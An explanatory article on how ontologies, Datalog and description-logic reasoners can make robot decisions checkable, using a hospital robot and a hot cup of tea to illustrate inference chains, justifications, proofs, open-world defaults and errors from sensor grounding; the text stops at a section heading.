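# Reasoning over ontologies as a way to make robot decisions checkable

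## What ontologies are and why they are proposed for robots

In computer science, an ontology is a machine-readable description of the kinds of things in a domain and the rules that relate them. The word comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists. Hospitals use ontologies to keep disease names consistent between records, and biologists use them to describe what genes do. An ontology for a robot typically covers objects, places, actions and the robot's own capabilities. Given such an ontology and some facts about the room, a program can infer things that no engineer entered by hand, such as that a particular cup must stay upright, and list the steps that led to that conclusion. Researchers propose ontologies for robots largely because of this list of steps, since more and more robot behaviour comes from neural networks, which produce movements without one.

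### Facts, rules and reasoners

An ontology is a vocabulary together with general if-then rules that use it. For a robot that carries tea, the vocabulary could include "cup", "tea", "liquid" and "contains", and the rules could include "tea is a liquid" and "a cup with liquid in it must stay upright while it moves". An ontology combined with facts, which are statements about particular things such as "cup 1 contains tea", is a knowledge base. A reasoner is a program that computes what follows logically from a knowledge base, in the simplest case by applying rules to facts until nothing new comes out. In this example, it derives that cup 1 must stay upright while it moves, which nobody wrote into the knowledge base. The steps from the stored fact to that conclusion, each applying a stated rule, make up an inference chain.

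Keeping facts separate from rules is useful when the situation changes. Suppose a host's rules include "satay sauce contains peanuts" and "never serve guests anything that contains what they are allergic to". The facts are that Maria is allergic to peanuts and that the blue bowl holds satay sauce, so the host should not serve Maria from the blue bowl. If someone washes the bowl and fills it with fruit, one fact changes and the conclusion no longer follows. The rules stay the same, and they would work equally well for another guest with a different allergy.

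Many systems store their facts as a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations between them. A railway map is close to being one, with stations as the things and "is the next stop after" as the relation. An ontology might add to the map the rule that a station has no step-free access while its only lift is out of order. A reasoner could then find every journey currently closed to wheelchair users.

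Tom Gruber defined an ontology in 1993 as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", which is accurate but hard for a newcomer to understand. *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair* (2026) divides an ontology into classes of things, typed relations, limits on what each relation may connect, and explicit constraints. In the kitchen, "cup" and "liquid" are classes, and "contains" is a relation that may only connect a container to a substance. A constraint might be that nothing is both a cup and a liquid. Software could then infer that anything classed as a cup is not a liquid, which it couldn't infer from a photo-tagging program's label "cup" alone.

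The approach predates the use of the word "ontology" in computing. In the 1970s researchers built expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from hundreds of if-then rules collected from specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on blood infections, could answer the question "why?" by displaying the rule it was applying. Other notations, especially diagrams of linked concepts, often had no exact meaning, so two programs could interpret the same diagram differently. Description logic, which grew out of Ronald Brachman's KL-ONE system in the 1980s, defined such notations mathematically. Its general statements are called axioms, and most versions limit what an author may write so that a reasoner always finishes. The World Wide Web Consortium made description logic the basis of its web ontology language, OWL, in 2004. Database researchers had separately developed Datalog,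 a rule language that allows recursion, meaning that a rule can use its own conclusions as input, as when the ancestor of an ancestor is an ancestor. Reasoners based on Datalog and its extensions now apply many ontologies to very large stores of facts, including those of banks. Robotics has drawn on both lines of work in systems such as KnowRob, which processes knowledge for robots, and CORA, a core vocabulary for the field. *An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities* (2025) lists several more, including the standard ontologies of the engineering association IEEE.

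### What a learned policy leaves out

In robotics, a policy is a mapping from a robot's current situation to its next action. In a learned policy, this mapping comes from parameters, which are numbers fitted to examples during training. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) follows one request, to bring the red book on the table to the sofa, through an explicit system and a learned one.

The explicit system contains statements such as "the book is on the table" and a description of each action. Picking up the book requires that the gripper is free and the book is within reach; afterwards the robot holds the book, and the book is no longer on the table. A planner, a program that searches for a workable sequence of actions, can then combine approaching the table, grasping the book, approaching the sofa and placing the book there. The same descriptions can be reused if the request grows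 to include a vase. For the learned system, an expert supplies demonstrations, which are recordings of the robot's sensor readings and movements, and training adjusts the network until it produces suitable movements from new images. The network can thus learn exactly how the fingers should approach the book, which is very hard to program by hand. But it may never represent "the robot holds the book" in a form that another program can use, and a command to close the gripper, as Quartey points out, is not sufficient evidence that the book is in it.

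The most general learned policies are vision-language-action models, one of the four main types of model that *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) distinguishes. They take camera images and an instruction in words and output movements. In OpenVLA, a much-studied example, each action of the robot arm consists of seven output units, and the network picks one of 256 levels for each (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, 2026).

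It is hard to find the reasons for a robot's movements by inspecting its neural network. The network's billions of parameters are the same whatever the robot is doing, so they cannot by themselves explain why it made one movement rather than another. The activations, intermediate values that the network computes from the current image, do change with the situation. But *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports that no single coordinate of a layer's activation has a meaning that a person could name. This is because of superposition, in which the network represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates. Each coordinate therefore mixes parts of many quantities, and one quantity, such as what the gripper will do next, is spread over several coordinates.

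Mechanistic interpretability, the rival approach, leaves the network as it is and tries to break it into components that people can understand. This is difficult because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things, such as the one in a vision model, described by Anthropic (2023), that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a larger set of features, only a few of them active at a time. Language models may not need this step, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons can be as sparse a basis as those features. In OpenVLA, however, Ahmed and colleagues found no neuron that passed their naming test, while autoencoder features did pass it, on starting positions and a task that were not used to choose the names. Forcing one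 named feature to a high value drove the arm in the named direction for twelve of fourteen motion concepts. When a language model used these features to diagnose 48 failed OpenVLA runs, it identified the right type of failure in only 15. The features are an advance in reading a policy, but they record only part of what the network represented, and an action does not follow from them as a conclusion follows from premises.

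### What a chain lets someone check

The argument for using ontologies in robots is that if a robot's decision follows from written rules and recorded facts, another person or program can check each step from those rules and facts to the decision. The rules and facts themselves may still be false.

The checker in this claim doesn't need to trust the reasoner or know how it searched. The checker only has to confirm, for each step, that the rule gives the stated result when applied to the facts listed with it. For an action to "follow from" these steps, the robot must also have used them to choose it. If a network picks an action and a second program then assembles rules that would have justified it, the chain may pass every check and still be no evidence of why the robot acted.

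Suppose the robot's vision software mistakes a full cup of tea for an empty one and records "cup 1 is empty". A rule permits the robot to carry empty cups at any angle. The reasoner validly concludes that the robot may tip the cup on its side, and the tea spills. An auditor who checks the chain of reasoning will find no faulty step, because the error is in the recorded fact. Quartey makes the same point about plans, that a plan can satisfy its specification even when the specification misrepresents what the person asked for.

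A chain of reasoning is more useful for some purposes than others, and the word "trustworthy" tends to hide these differences. A chain helps most with verification, which means showing that a system meets a stated requirement. For example, if a robot must never tip a cup whose recorded contents are liquid, a program can check a particular decision against that requirement. For many rule languages, it can also search for any combination of facts under which the rules would permit the forbidden action.

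Validation means finding out whether the requirement and the assumptions behind it are right. The kitchen rule from earlier is flawed because it forbids the robot to pour, and also to tilt a travel cup with a tight lid, which is harmless. Checking decisions against the rule would not reveal these flaws. A chain of inferences gives the reviewer a list of its assumptions, which is more than a learned policy offers, but evidence about those assumptions has to come from people who know kitchens and from trials with real cups. Quartey makes a similar distinction between formal reasoning, which establishes properties within a model, and empirical tests, which examine how well the model matches the environment.

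Explanation is a separate task because it has to leave a person better informed. In reviewing robots that explain themselves, *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) adopts an existing division of the questions people ask a robot into what it is going to do, how, and why. The "why" is the hardest to answer, partly because a good answer depends on the intentions of the person asking. People often want to know why the robot chose one action rather than another, but the chain of inferences behind the chosen action may contain nothing about the alternative. Getting that information requires running the reasoner again on altered facts. The chain does provide material for a faithful explanation, meaning one that reports what actually supported the decision. Language models are good at phrasing explanations but weak at keeping them faithful.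 *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) notes that they often lack information about a robot's internal states and produce fluent text with no basis in them, and it proposes using ontologies to supply the content.

### The argument from tacit knowledge

One old objection to ontologies is that they miss what is difficult about robots. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, wrote in 1988 that computers reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers fairly easily, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old is difficult or impossible. He explained this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution, which has refined seeing and moving for a billion years and abstract thought for perhaps a hundred thousand. The objection also draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's earlier remark that "we can know more than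 we can tell". Much human skill is tacit, meaning that its owner cannot put it into words, and an ontology holds only what somebody has put into words. If the hard part of a robot's work is seeing and grasping, and nobody can write down how to do either, an ontology does not make that part easier.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, answered the argument from tacit knowledge in a 2021 column for Communications of the ACM, *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge*. He grants that attempts to write rules for recognizing faces failed and that learning from labelled examples succeeded, but he objects to learning everything this way, including things that people can state. He cites researchers who had a system learn Rubik's cube from billions of examples even though the puzzle's rules are simple and known. He compares this to joining a company, refusing to hear its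 standard procedures and working them out by observation. On this view, a robot would learn tacit skills from examples, such as how to close two fingers on a glass vial, but would be told which patient should receive the vial, because a doctor has written that down and the hospital must answer for it.

Moravec's half of the argument is also weak, because nobody has tested the paradox, as Narayanan (2026) observes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. It seems to hold only because researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Narayanan also argues that symbolic reasoning works well only in closed, narrow domains with a full set of rules, like chess, and becomes brittle outside them. This is a more serious objection to ontologies than Moravec's, because it applies to the explicit part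 of the job too. A kitchen is not a closed domain, as the cup with the lid showed, and every exception that someone must foresee and write down adds work.

Part of Kambhampati's reply is also out of date. In 2021 he judged that systems that only learn were far from sharing and using explicit knowledge as people do. Language models now state rules and apply them in ordinary prose, so it is hard to maintain that people must write explicit knowledge into a machine by hand because it could not learn it otherwise. The argument that written rules make decisions checkable still holds. A network that has learned the hospital's procedure may follow it on every trial, but nobody can point to the step at which the procedure decided this patient's case, as they could with a written rule and a recorded fact.

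This reply supports using ontologies for decisions that depend on knowledge people have already put into words, and leaves seeing and gripping to learned models. These tasks can overlap. "Is the cup empty?" is an explicit question, but answering it takes tacit skill, and a camera system gives a degree of confidence where a plain rule needs a yes or a no. Daniele Meli, who argues for logic in robots in AIhub's *Think like a human* (2023), says the main limitation still to overcome is the amount of computation needed to combine logical deduction with probability. *Bridging Bots* (2025) focuses on the step before reasoning, turning raw sensor input into symbolic statements that a reasoner can use.

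## How a reasoner derives a conclusion and records each step

Suppose a patient asks a hospital robot for a cup. The robot's knowledge base holds three facts: the cup contains tea, the tea is at 78 °C, and the cup is white. It also holds four rules: tea is a liquid; a liquid above 60 °C is hot; a cup containing hot liquid is a scald hazard; and the robot must not hand a scald hazard to a patient. From these seven statements, a reasoner can derive in four steps that the robot must not hand over the cup.

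1. The cup contains tea, and tea is a liquid, so the cup contains a liquid.
2. This liquid measures 78 °C, and a liquid above 60 °C is hot, so the liquid is hot.
3. A cup containing hot liquid is a scald hazard, so the cup is a scald hazard.
4. The robot must not hand a scald hazard to a patient, so it must not hand this cup to a patient.

The cup's colour was among the available facts, but the derivation doesn't use it because no rule connects colour to anything else. The refusal would be the same if the cup were blue. If the tea cooled to 50 °C, however, the second step would fail, and so would every step after it. A working system would need a few more facts, such as that the person asking is a patient, but the argument would have the same structure.

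Different kinds of reasoner would all arrive at this refusal, though the records they leave of how they got there differ a great deal.

### Applying rules until nothing new appears

The most direct method is forward chaining. The reasoner applies every rule to all the facts that fit it, adds the results to its store, and repeats with the larger store. In the cup example, the first round adds the fact that the cup contains a liquid, the second that the liquid is hot, the third that the cup is a scald hazard, and the fourth that the robot must not hand it over. The fifth round adds nothing, so the reasoner stops.

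Zhao, Subotić and Scholz (2019), in *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog*, give the standard definition. If I is the current set of facts, one round computes

Γ(I) = I ∪ {t : some rule yields t from facts in I}

and the reasoner has finished when Γ(I) = I. A set with this property is a fixpoint, since a further round leaves it unchanged. Plain Datalog always reaches one, because its rules only combine names that are already in the store. With 100 names there are at most 10,000 facts of the form "x touches y".

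Logicians use models to determine whether the fixpoint contains the right facts. A model is any situation, real or imagined, in which all the facts and rules are true. A knowledge base entails a statement if the statement is true in every model. A reasoner is sound if it derives only entailed statements, and complete if it derives all of them. An unsound reasoner might cause a robot to refuse a glass of cold water. An incomplete one might miss the scald hazard, and its output would not reveal the omission. Forward chaining in Datalog is sound and complete for facts because the definitions of Datalog through models, through the fixpoint and through proofs are equivalent, as Calautti, Milani and Pieris (2026) recall in *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries*.

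Forward chaining usually discards the steps, though. It leaves a table of facts that doesn't distinguish derived facts, such as "the cup is a scald hazard", from given ones, such as "the cup is white". Storing a full derivation for every fact as it appears would fix this, but it takes a lot of computing resources. *Datalog with First-Class Facts* (2024) explains a less demanding method, which is to work out the derivation later, and only for the facts that someone wants explained.

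As a compromise, Zhao and colleagues designed a system that stores two numbers with each derived fact, one identifying the rule that produced it and the other giving the height of its lowest proof tree. A proof tree has the conclusion at its root and stored facts at its leaves, and each rule application links a fact to the facts it came from. Stored facts have height 0, so the refusal in the example has height 4. To explain the refusal, the system looks up the rule that produced it, searches for facts of lower height that fit the rule, and repeats this until it reaches stored facts. The researchers built the method into Soufflé, a Datalog engine, and tested it on analyses of Java programs that derived tens of millions of facts. On average, it increased running time by 27% and memory use by 45%. Some of the proof trees were more than 200 levels high, so the system displays a few levels at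 a time.

The heights also keep explanations from going in circles, because the lowest tree contains no loops. Suppose a rule states that if x touches y, then y touches x. From "the cup touches the saucer", a reasoner can derive that the saucer touches the cup, then derive the first fact again, and so on. Each repetition gives another valid proof, so a single fact can have infinitely many proofs, as Calautti and colleagues show with a similar case.

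### Rules about things that have no name

A plain Datalog rule can only relate things that the knowledge base already names. Ontologies often also need rules asserting that something exists without identifying it, such as "if a cup contains a liquid, someone filled it." These are called existential rules, and the standard procedure for applying them is the chase, which *About the Multi-Head Linear Restricted Chase Termination* (2025) traces to the database theory of the late 1970s.

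The chase extends forward chaining by adding a placeholder when a rule requires something to exist and nothing in the store fits. For the cup, it adds an unnamed person, n1, and the fact that n1 filled the cup. Other rules can then apply to n1 as they would to anyone else. However, n1 might be a nurse whom the knowledge base already names, so the chase must not treat n1 as a new member of staff. The placeholder supports the answer "yes" to "did someone fill the cup?" but provides no name in answer to "who filled it?". Berger, Pieris and colleagues (2018), in *The Space-Efficient Core of Vadalog*, state the general result that the query answers that hold in every model are exactly those that the query finds in the chase's output and that contain only named things. This output is a universal model, meaning that it contains only what the facts and rules already imply. Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and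 colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Ontology-Mediated Query Answers using Proofs over Universal Models (Technical Report)*, used such models to construct proofs for query answers, so reasoning that involves an unnamed person can have a proof too.

The drawback is that the chase may never stop. *The Chase in Lean* (Gerlach, 2026) gives an example with a single rule, which could be read as "anyone to whom somebody reports also reports to somebody". Starting from one nurse who reports to one manager, the chase adds a manager above that manager, then another above the new one, and so on forever.

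The order in which the chase applies rules can determine whether it stops. *Restricted Chase Termination* (Carral, Gerlach and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that starts with a single bicycle. Its rules are that every bicycle has some wheel as a part, every wheel is part of some bicycle, and "has part" and "is part of" are converses. The chase first adds an unnamed wheel. If it next records that this wheel is part of the original bicycle, every rule holds and it stops with four facts. If it applies the rule about wheels first, it adds a second bicycle, which then needs its own wheel, and this can continue forever.

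No program can decide, for every set of rules, whether the chase will stop. Carral and colleagues also proved that one version of this problem is much harder than a published theorem had stated. Gerlach cites this error among the reasons for rebuilding the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. The resulting library has about 19,000 lines and includes a checked proof that the chase produces a universal model, or a set of them when rules contain "or". It doesn't cover the engines people run. Gerlach observes that every optimization in these engines adds code that the user has to trust, although their makers present them as trustworthy because rules are simple.

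### Proving a conclusion by ruling out its opposite

Many reasoners for OWL, the web ontology language, instead use the tableau method, which starts from the conclusion to be tested. To find out whether the cup is a scald hazard, they assume that it is not and try to construct a model in which this assumption, the facts and the axioms are all true. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, no such model exists, and the knowledge base entails that the cup is a scald hazard. In general, a knowledge base K entails a statement α exactly when K together with "not α" has no model.

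A tableau reasoner treats an axiom as a choice. For the contents of the cup, "tea is a liquid" becomes "either this is not tea, or it is a liquid". The first option contradicts a stored fact, so the reasoner goes back and takes the second. The next axiom becomes "either this is not a liquid above 60 °C, or it is hot", and the reasoner again rejects the first option and takes the second. For the cup itself, the third axiom becomes "either this contains no hot liquid, or it is a scald hazard". The first option contradicts the earlier choices and the second contradicts the initial assumption, so no options remain and the proof is complete.

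Even in this small case, the reasoner's log would be tedious to read. The reasoner applies each axiom to each thing in its model, so it also has to choose between "not tea" and "a liquid" for the cup, and again for the patient. Axioms that assert existence add unnamed things, as in the chase. To avoid adding them forever, the reasoner stops expanding a thing once its description repeats that of another, a technique called blocking. The log therefore mixes useful steps with abandoned guesses and unnamed things, and it ends in a contradiction instead of the conclusion.

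A tableau reasoner may have to make an enormous number of guesses. *Hypertableau Reasoning for Description Logics* (Motik, Shearer and Horrocks, 2014) gives an abstract example, which packaging can illustrate. Anything that holds a contaminated item is itself contaminated. A contaminated swab lies in a bag, the bag in a box, and so on through many layers, and a record lists the outermost crate as clean. Applying the axiom forwards, from contents to container, marks one layer after another as contaminated until it contradicts the record. A tableau reasoner instead has to guess at every layer whether the container holds nothing contaminated or is itself contaminated. If it takes the layers in an unlucky order, each revised guess forces it to repeat earlier ones, and the work grows exponentially with the number of layers. Motik and colleagues built a reasoner, HermiT, that applies such axioms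 forwards. It makes no guesses when the axioms offer no real alternatives, as in several large medical ontologies, including SNOMED CT.

### Finding the statements that a conclusion needs

Someone who wants to know why the robot refused may not need the search at all, only the statements on which the refusal depends. For a knowledge base K and a conclusion α, a justification is a subset J of K such that

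J ⊨ α, and J′ ⊭ α for every proper subset J′ of J,

where ⊨ stands for "entails". The hot cup has one justification. It consists of the four rules, the fact that the cup contains tea and the temperature reading. With the colour added, the set would still entail the refusal but would no longer be minimal.

A program can find one justification using any reasoner that can check whether a conclusion follows. Starting with the whole knowledge base, the program removes one statement at a time and puts it back only if the conclusion no longer follows. For the cup, this takes seven runs of the reasoner and removes only the statement about its colour. One pass is enough because adding statements never invalidates a conclusion in these logics, so a statement that was needed when the program tested it is still needed after others are removed.

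To find all justifications, the program starts from the first one and searches for others. Suppose the cup also carries a "hot contents" label, and another rule makes any cup with that label a scald hazard. After finding the justification that uses the temperature, the program removes one of its members, say the reading, from the knowledge base and searches again. This time it finds the justification that uses the label. It repeats this for each other member of the first justification, and then for the members of every new one, ending a branch of removals when the conclusion no longer follows. The search finds every justification because all of them are minimal, so none contains another. Any justification already found therefore has a member that an undiscovered one lacks, and removing that member leaves the undiscovered one intact. Ontology researchers adapted the procedure from a method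 that Raymond Reiter published in 1987 for diagnosing faulty devices.

The search can take very long because the number of justifications can grow exponentially with the number of records. Suppose a meal tray is ready to serve once it has passed ten checks, and each check has two records, a nurse's and a scanner's, either of which is enough. A justification contains one record for each check, so these 20 records give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 justifications. With twenty checks there would be more than a million. Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2020) note in *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* that this can happen even in EL, a small description logic that has "and" and "some" but no "or". In EL a program can find one justification in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. But deciding whether there is a justification with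 at most n statements is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems.

Datalog research faces the same problem of too many explanations. Datalog's counterpart to a justification is why-provenance, which collects the set of stored facts at the leaves of each proof tree. These sets omit the rules and need not be minimal, since a proof with unnecessary steps brings in extra facts. Calautti and colleagues propose giving the user a few sets that differ from one another as much as possible. Finding the best selection is very hard, and their exact methods were practical only for up to three sets. An approximate method, which guarantees at least half of the greatest possible total difference, handled larger selections, mostly in well under a second.

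### Proofs, and why they can come afterwards

A justification lists the statements a conclusion follows from, and a proof also shows the intermediate steps. Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues define a proof by four conditions: it starts only from statements in the knowledge base (or from logical truths), the premises of each step entail its result, no statement depends on itself, and everything leads to one conclusion. Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues point out in *In the Eye of the Beholder* that, under this definition, a justification is a very short proof with all its steps merged into one.

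Merging steps saves space but can hide where an error occurred. Suppose the thermometer reports in Fahrenheit, the software stores its number as Celsius, and the tea is really at about 26 °C. Every statement in the justification looks reasonable, but in the four-step proof, a nurse holding the lukewarm cup can see that "the cup contains a liquid" is true and "the liquid is hot" is false. The mistake must be in the second step, in either the reading or the threshold, so nobody has to question the rule about scald hazards.

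A separate program can build the proof, so it doesn't have to come from the reasoner's own log. ELK, a fast reasoner for EL, works forwards and can return the rule applications that produced a given result, which another program can assemble into a proof. Few reasoners for richer logics offer this, but a method published by Alrabbaa and colleagues in 2020 builds proofs for these logics by "forgetting". Starting from a justification, the program eliminates one term at a time while preserving everything that follows about the remaining terms. With the cup, forgetting "liquid" leaves the rules "tea above 60 °C is hot" and "a cup containing hot tea is a scald hazard". Forgetting "hot" then leaves "a cup containing tea above 60 °C is a scald hazard". Each new rule follows from earlier ones, so the eliminations, put in order, form a proof. The method needs only a reasoner that gives correct answers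 and a tool that eliminates terms. On 1,573 distinct inferences from real ontologies, its proofs were often simpler than ELK's by several measures.

A proof assembled in this way may look nothing like the search that preceded it. It still establishes the conclusion, because whether the premises entail a conclusion does not depend on how the reasoner found it. If a faulty reasoner outputs a conclusion that does not follow from the premises, no valid proof of it exists.

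The hospital robot refuses because the reasoner returned "must not hand over", and the proof shows that this result follows from the knowledge base. The proof therefore helps explain the refusal, unlike the rules discussed earlier, which are assembled after a neural network has acted and are no evidence of why the robot acted. However, the proof does not show which facts the reasoner used. If the cup is both measured and labelled, the reasoner may have relied on the label while the proof cites the temperature. This does not affect whether the refusal was correct, but an engineer looking for the sensor that triggered it would need the log.

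### What a richer language costs

The more an ontology language can express, the longer a reasoner may need. Reasoning in OWL 2 DL is guaranteed to finish, and smaller profiles of OWL 2 give up some of its vocabulary for speed. One of these profiles is OWL 2 EL, which is based on the description logic EL. Rule languages, notably warded Datalog with existential rules, offer another compromise between expressiveness and speed.

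| Language | What it adds | What it leaves out | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWL 2 DL | "or", "not", "only", counting | conditions that form a loop, relations among three or more things | doubly exponential in the size of the knowledge base |
| OWL 2 EL | "and", "some", "nothing is both" | "or", "only", counting | polynomial in the size of the knowledge base |
| Warded Datalog with existential rules | recursion, looped conditions, relations among any number of things | "or" in conclusions, free use of unnamed things | polynomial in the amount of data, for fixed rules |

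Doubly exponential means growth like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which exceeds four billion at n = 5. Ordinary ontologies rarely come near this limit, and good reasoners handle many of them quickly. But a robot that has to answer while a patient holds out a hand needs a useful bound on the delay, which OWL 2 DL doesn't provide. Reasoning can be slow even in much weaker logics. According to *Combining Proofs for Description Logic and Concrete Domain Reasoning (Technical Report)* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2023), adding full negation to EL, which brings "or" and "only" with it, raises the worst-case reasoning time from polynomial to exponential.

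The rules about the hot cup need little more than EL, except for the comparison of 78 with 60. The 2023 report explains that reasoning in EL still takes polynomial time with either comparisons such as "x is greater than 60" or linear equations, provided that each constraint concerns a single object. Allowing both kinds together removes that guarantee, because they can express an "or" that nobody wrote. For example, if x + y = 0, then x is positive, x is zero, or y is positive. At the time, no reasoner, including ELK, supported either kind. The researchers therefore wrote a procedure that alternates between ELK and a separate solver for the numbers, and combines their work into a single proof. An engineer could avoid the problem by having the sensor software store "above 60 °C" as a fact, but then the comparison would not appear in the proof for a person to check.

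Other rules suit Datalog better. One example is a rule that raises an alert when a patient's own nurse has flagged a cup on that patient's table. Patient, nurse and cup form a triangle, but OWL axioms follow branching paths from one thing to the next and cannot in general require the two ends of a path to meet. *The Vadalog System* (Bellomarini, Sallinger and Gottlob, 2018) gives another example, a marriage stored as one relation between two people, a place, a start date and an end date. A Datalog rule can state that this relation is symmetric, which most ontology languages cannot do.

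Query answering in Datalog with unrestricted existential rules is undecidable, which means that no program can answer every query correctly in finite time. Wardedness makes it decidable by limiting how placeholders for unnamed individuals spread. Bellomarini and colleagues illustrate it with two rules: every company has some key person, and a key person of one company is also a key person of any company it controls. The second rule can pass an unnamed person from company to company. It is warded because the unnamed person appears in only one of its conditions, and that condition shares only a named company with the other. Under this restriction, answering a query with a fixed set of rules takes time polynomial in the amount of data. This measure suits a robot because its facts change far more often than its rules.

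### When nobody has measured the tea

Without the temperature reading in the knowledge base, the reasoner can't complete the second step and stops after deriving that the cup contains a liquid. It no longer derives that the handover is forbidden, but it hasn't shown that the handover is safe either, because the remaining statements are consistent with the tea being at 78 °C or at 30 °C.

OWL uses the open-world assumption, under which a statement missing from the knowledge base is unknown, not false. Newcomers often find the results surprising. Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, in *In the Heart of the Beholder*, mention a pizza Margherita whose listed ingredients are all vegetarian. A reasoner cannot conclude that the pizza is vegetarian until someone adds that it has no other ingredients. The paper compares two ways of explaining why a conclusion is missing. One gives a counterexample, such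 as a model in which the tea in a cup is at 30 °C. The other, abduction, finds statements that would restore the conclusion if added, such as "the tea is above 60 °C".

The risk comes from the software around the reasoner. If the robot's control program hands over anything that the reasoner has not forbidden, it treats "unknown" as "allowed", so when the thermometer is broken the robot will hand over a cup of tea whatever its temperature. Databases commonly treat whatever they do not contain as false, which is called the closed-world assumption. This is reasonable for a list of today's appointments but not for the temperature of a drink.

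The usual solution is a default rule, which draws a conclusion in the absence of evidence to the contrary. For example, a rule could treat a cup containing a liquid as a scald hazard unless the liquid is known to be at 60 °C or below. Reiter formalized such rules in 1980. Datalog engines do something similar by counting "not p" as true when p is absent from the facts they have derived. As Zhao and colleagues explain, the standard safeguard is to compute the rules in layers, so that the engine finishes deriving every p before any rule relies on its absence. The engine would first work out which drinks are known to be cool, then apply the default to the rest. A rule that treats the cup as safe unless it is known to be hot is just as well formed, so someone who knows about scalds has to choose between the two defaults.

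In the logics described so far, a new fact can only add conclusions. With a default, a new fact can also remove one, as when a new reading of 30 °C cancels the refusal. Finding a justification by leaving out one statement at a time relies on this never happening, so the method does not work unchanged with defaults. The refusal also depends partly on a reading being absent from the knowledge base. For someone to check the refusal later, the record has to include the default rule and the fact that there was no reading when the robot decided.

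## Where a robot's facts and rules come from

The reasoner in the hospital example started from ready-made facts, such as "the cup contains tea". A working robot has to produce most of its facts from images and other measurements, usually with learned models. Connecting the terms of an ontology to what a robot senses and does is called grounding, and errors in grounding carry through all the reasoning that follows, even when each step is valid.

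### From a camera image to a stored fact

Suppose the robot's camera photographs the cup. A neural network called a detector marks a region of the picture and labels it "cup" with a score of 0.97. For the contents, it gives "tea" a score of 0.92 and "coffee" 0.05. The software matches this cup to cup 1, which it detected a moment ago, so it doesn't record a new cup. It then compares each score with a threshold, say 0.9. "Tea" passes, so the software adds "cup 1 contains tea" to the knowledge base. From then on, the reasoner treats the statement the same way as one that a nurse typed in.

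*Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota, Sridharan and Leonardis, 2021) describes a two-armed tabletop robot that works this way. The robot treats observations with a probability of about 0.9 or more as certain. It learned ten spatial words, including "above", "behind" and "touching", from labelled images. It stores a histogram of positions or distances for each word and compares new pairs of objects with these histograms. A rule can then derive "on" from "above" and "touching". The robot got roughly 15% of spatial relations wrong.

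The threshold discards information that the robot may need later. Scores of 0.91 and 0.999 produce the same fact, so nobody can tell from a chain of reasoning which of its premises were doubtful. The risk of error also grows with the number of premises. If a chain uses five facts that are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five are right only 59% of the time.

Applying a threshold loses more information when scores fall just below it. If the detector gives 0.55 to "tea" and 0.43 to "coffee", neither passes, and the knowledge base stores nothing about the contents, although the scores are good evidence that the cup contains a liquid. Since the ontology classifies both tea and coffee as liquids, the software could add the two scores and store "cup 1 contains a liquid". It has to add them before it applies the threshold, because the scores are discarded afterwards.

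A network's score may not match the probability that it is right. It may be right in only 75% of the cases it scores at 0.9, and engineers can discover this only by comparing its scores with the truth on new images. If a robot stores only facts that score above a threshold, raising the threshold means it stores fewer false facts but leaves more unknown. *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020) lists a low threshold, noisy sensors and incomplete knowledge among the causes of wrong inferences. The robot in that paper can withdraw a conclusion when later evidence contradicts it. This helps while the robot is still planning, but not once it has acted on the conclusion, for example by handing over a cup.

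### A thermometer that measures the air

Now suppose that the tea is at 78 °C, but the thermometer's probe has slipped out of the cup and measures the air, at 22 °C. The knowledge base contains the cautious default, under which a drink is a scald hazard unless it is known to be cool. Another rule allows the robot to hand over a drink that is not a scald hazard. The reasoner derives the following:

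1. The cup contains tea, and tea is a liquid, so the cup contains a liquid.
2. The liquid is at 22 °C, which is below 60 °C, so the default does not apply and the cup is not a scald hazard.
3. The robot may hand over the cup.

Every step is valid, and the patient may be scalded. The default covers a missing reading, but a wrong one switches it off.

An engineer can make this weak point visible by storing the thermometer's reading instead of the liquid's temperature. "Thermometer 1 read 22 °C at 10:14" is true even when the probe is in the air. The engineer then adds a separate rule that a liquid has the temperature its thermometer shows, unless there is a sign of a fault. This makes the chain one step longer, but it now includes the assumption that failed. Other facts can override that assumption, such as a record that someone filled the cup from a boiling kettle a minute earlier. Without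 such a fact, the robot still reaches the wrong conclusion.

Mota and colleagues use a similar precaution for a robot that has to carry a book from a library to an office. The sensor in its arm doesn't reliably detect whether the robot is holding anything, so one of the robot's rules forbids it to put down an object unless it knows the object is in its hand. When the sensor reading is unclear, the rule blocks the action, and the robot can look for the cause or gather more information.

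The knowledge needed to recognize a fault may not exist yet. In *Coupling Machine Learning with Ontology for Robotics Applications*, Zaki describes an experiment with Jackal, a small wheeled robot that drove around a square course. The faults included an interrupted laser scanner, drifting wheel measurements, a tyre that lost air on command, and a heavy bag of stones outside the scanner's field of view. A five-minute run produced about 200 megabytes of data in 82 files. Zaki trained a neural network on three of these files to distinguish normal driving from each fault. An expert still had to help turn the results into diagnostic rules for the ontology.

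### Reasoning with uncertain facts

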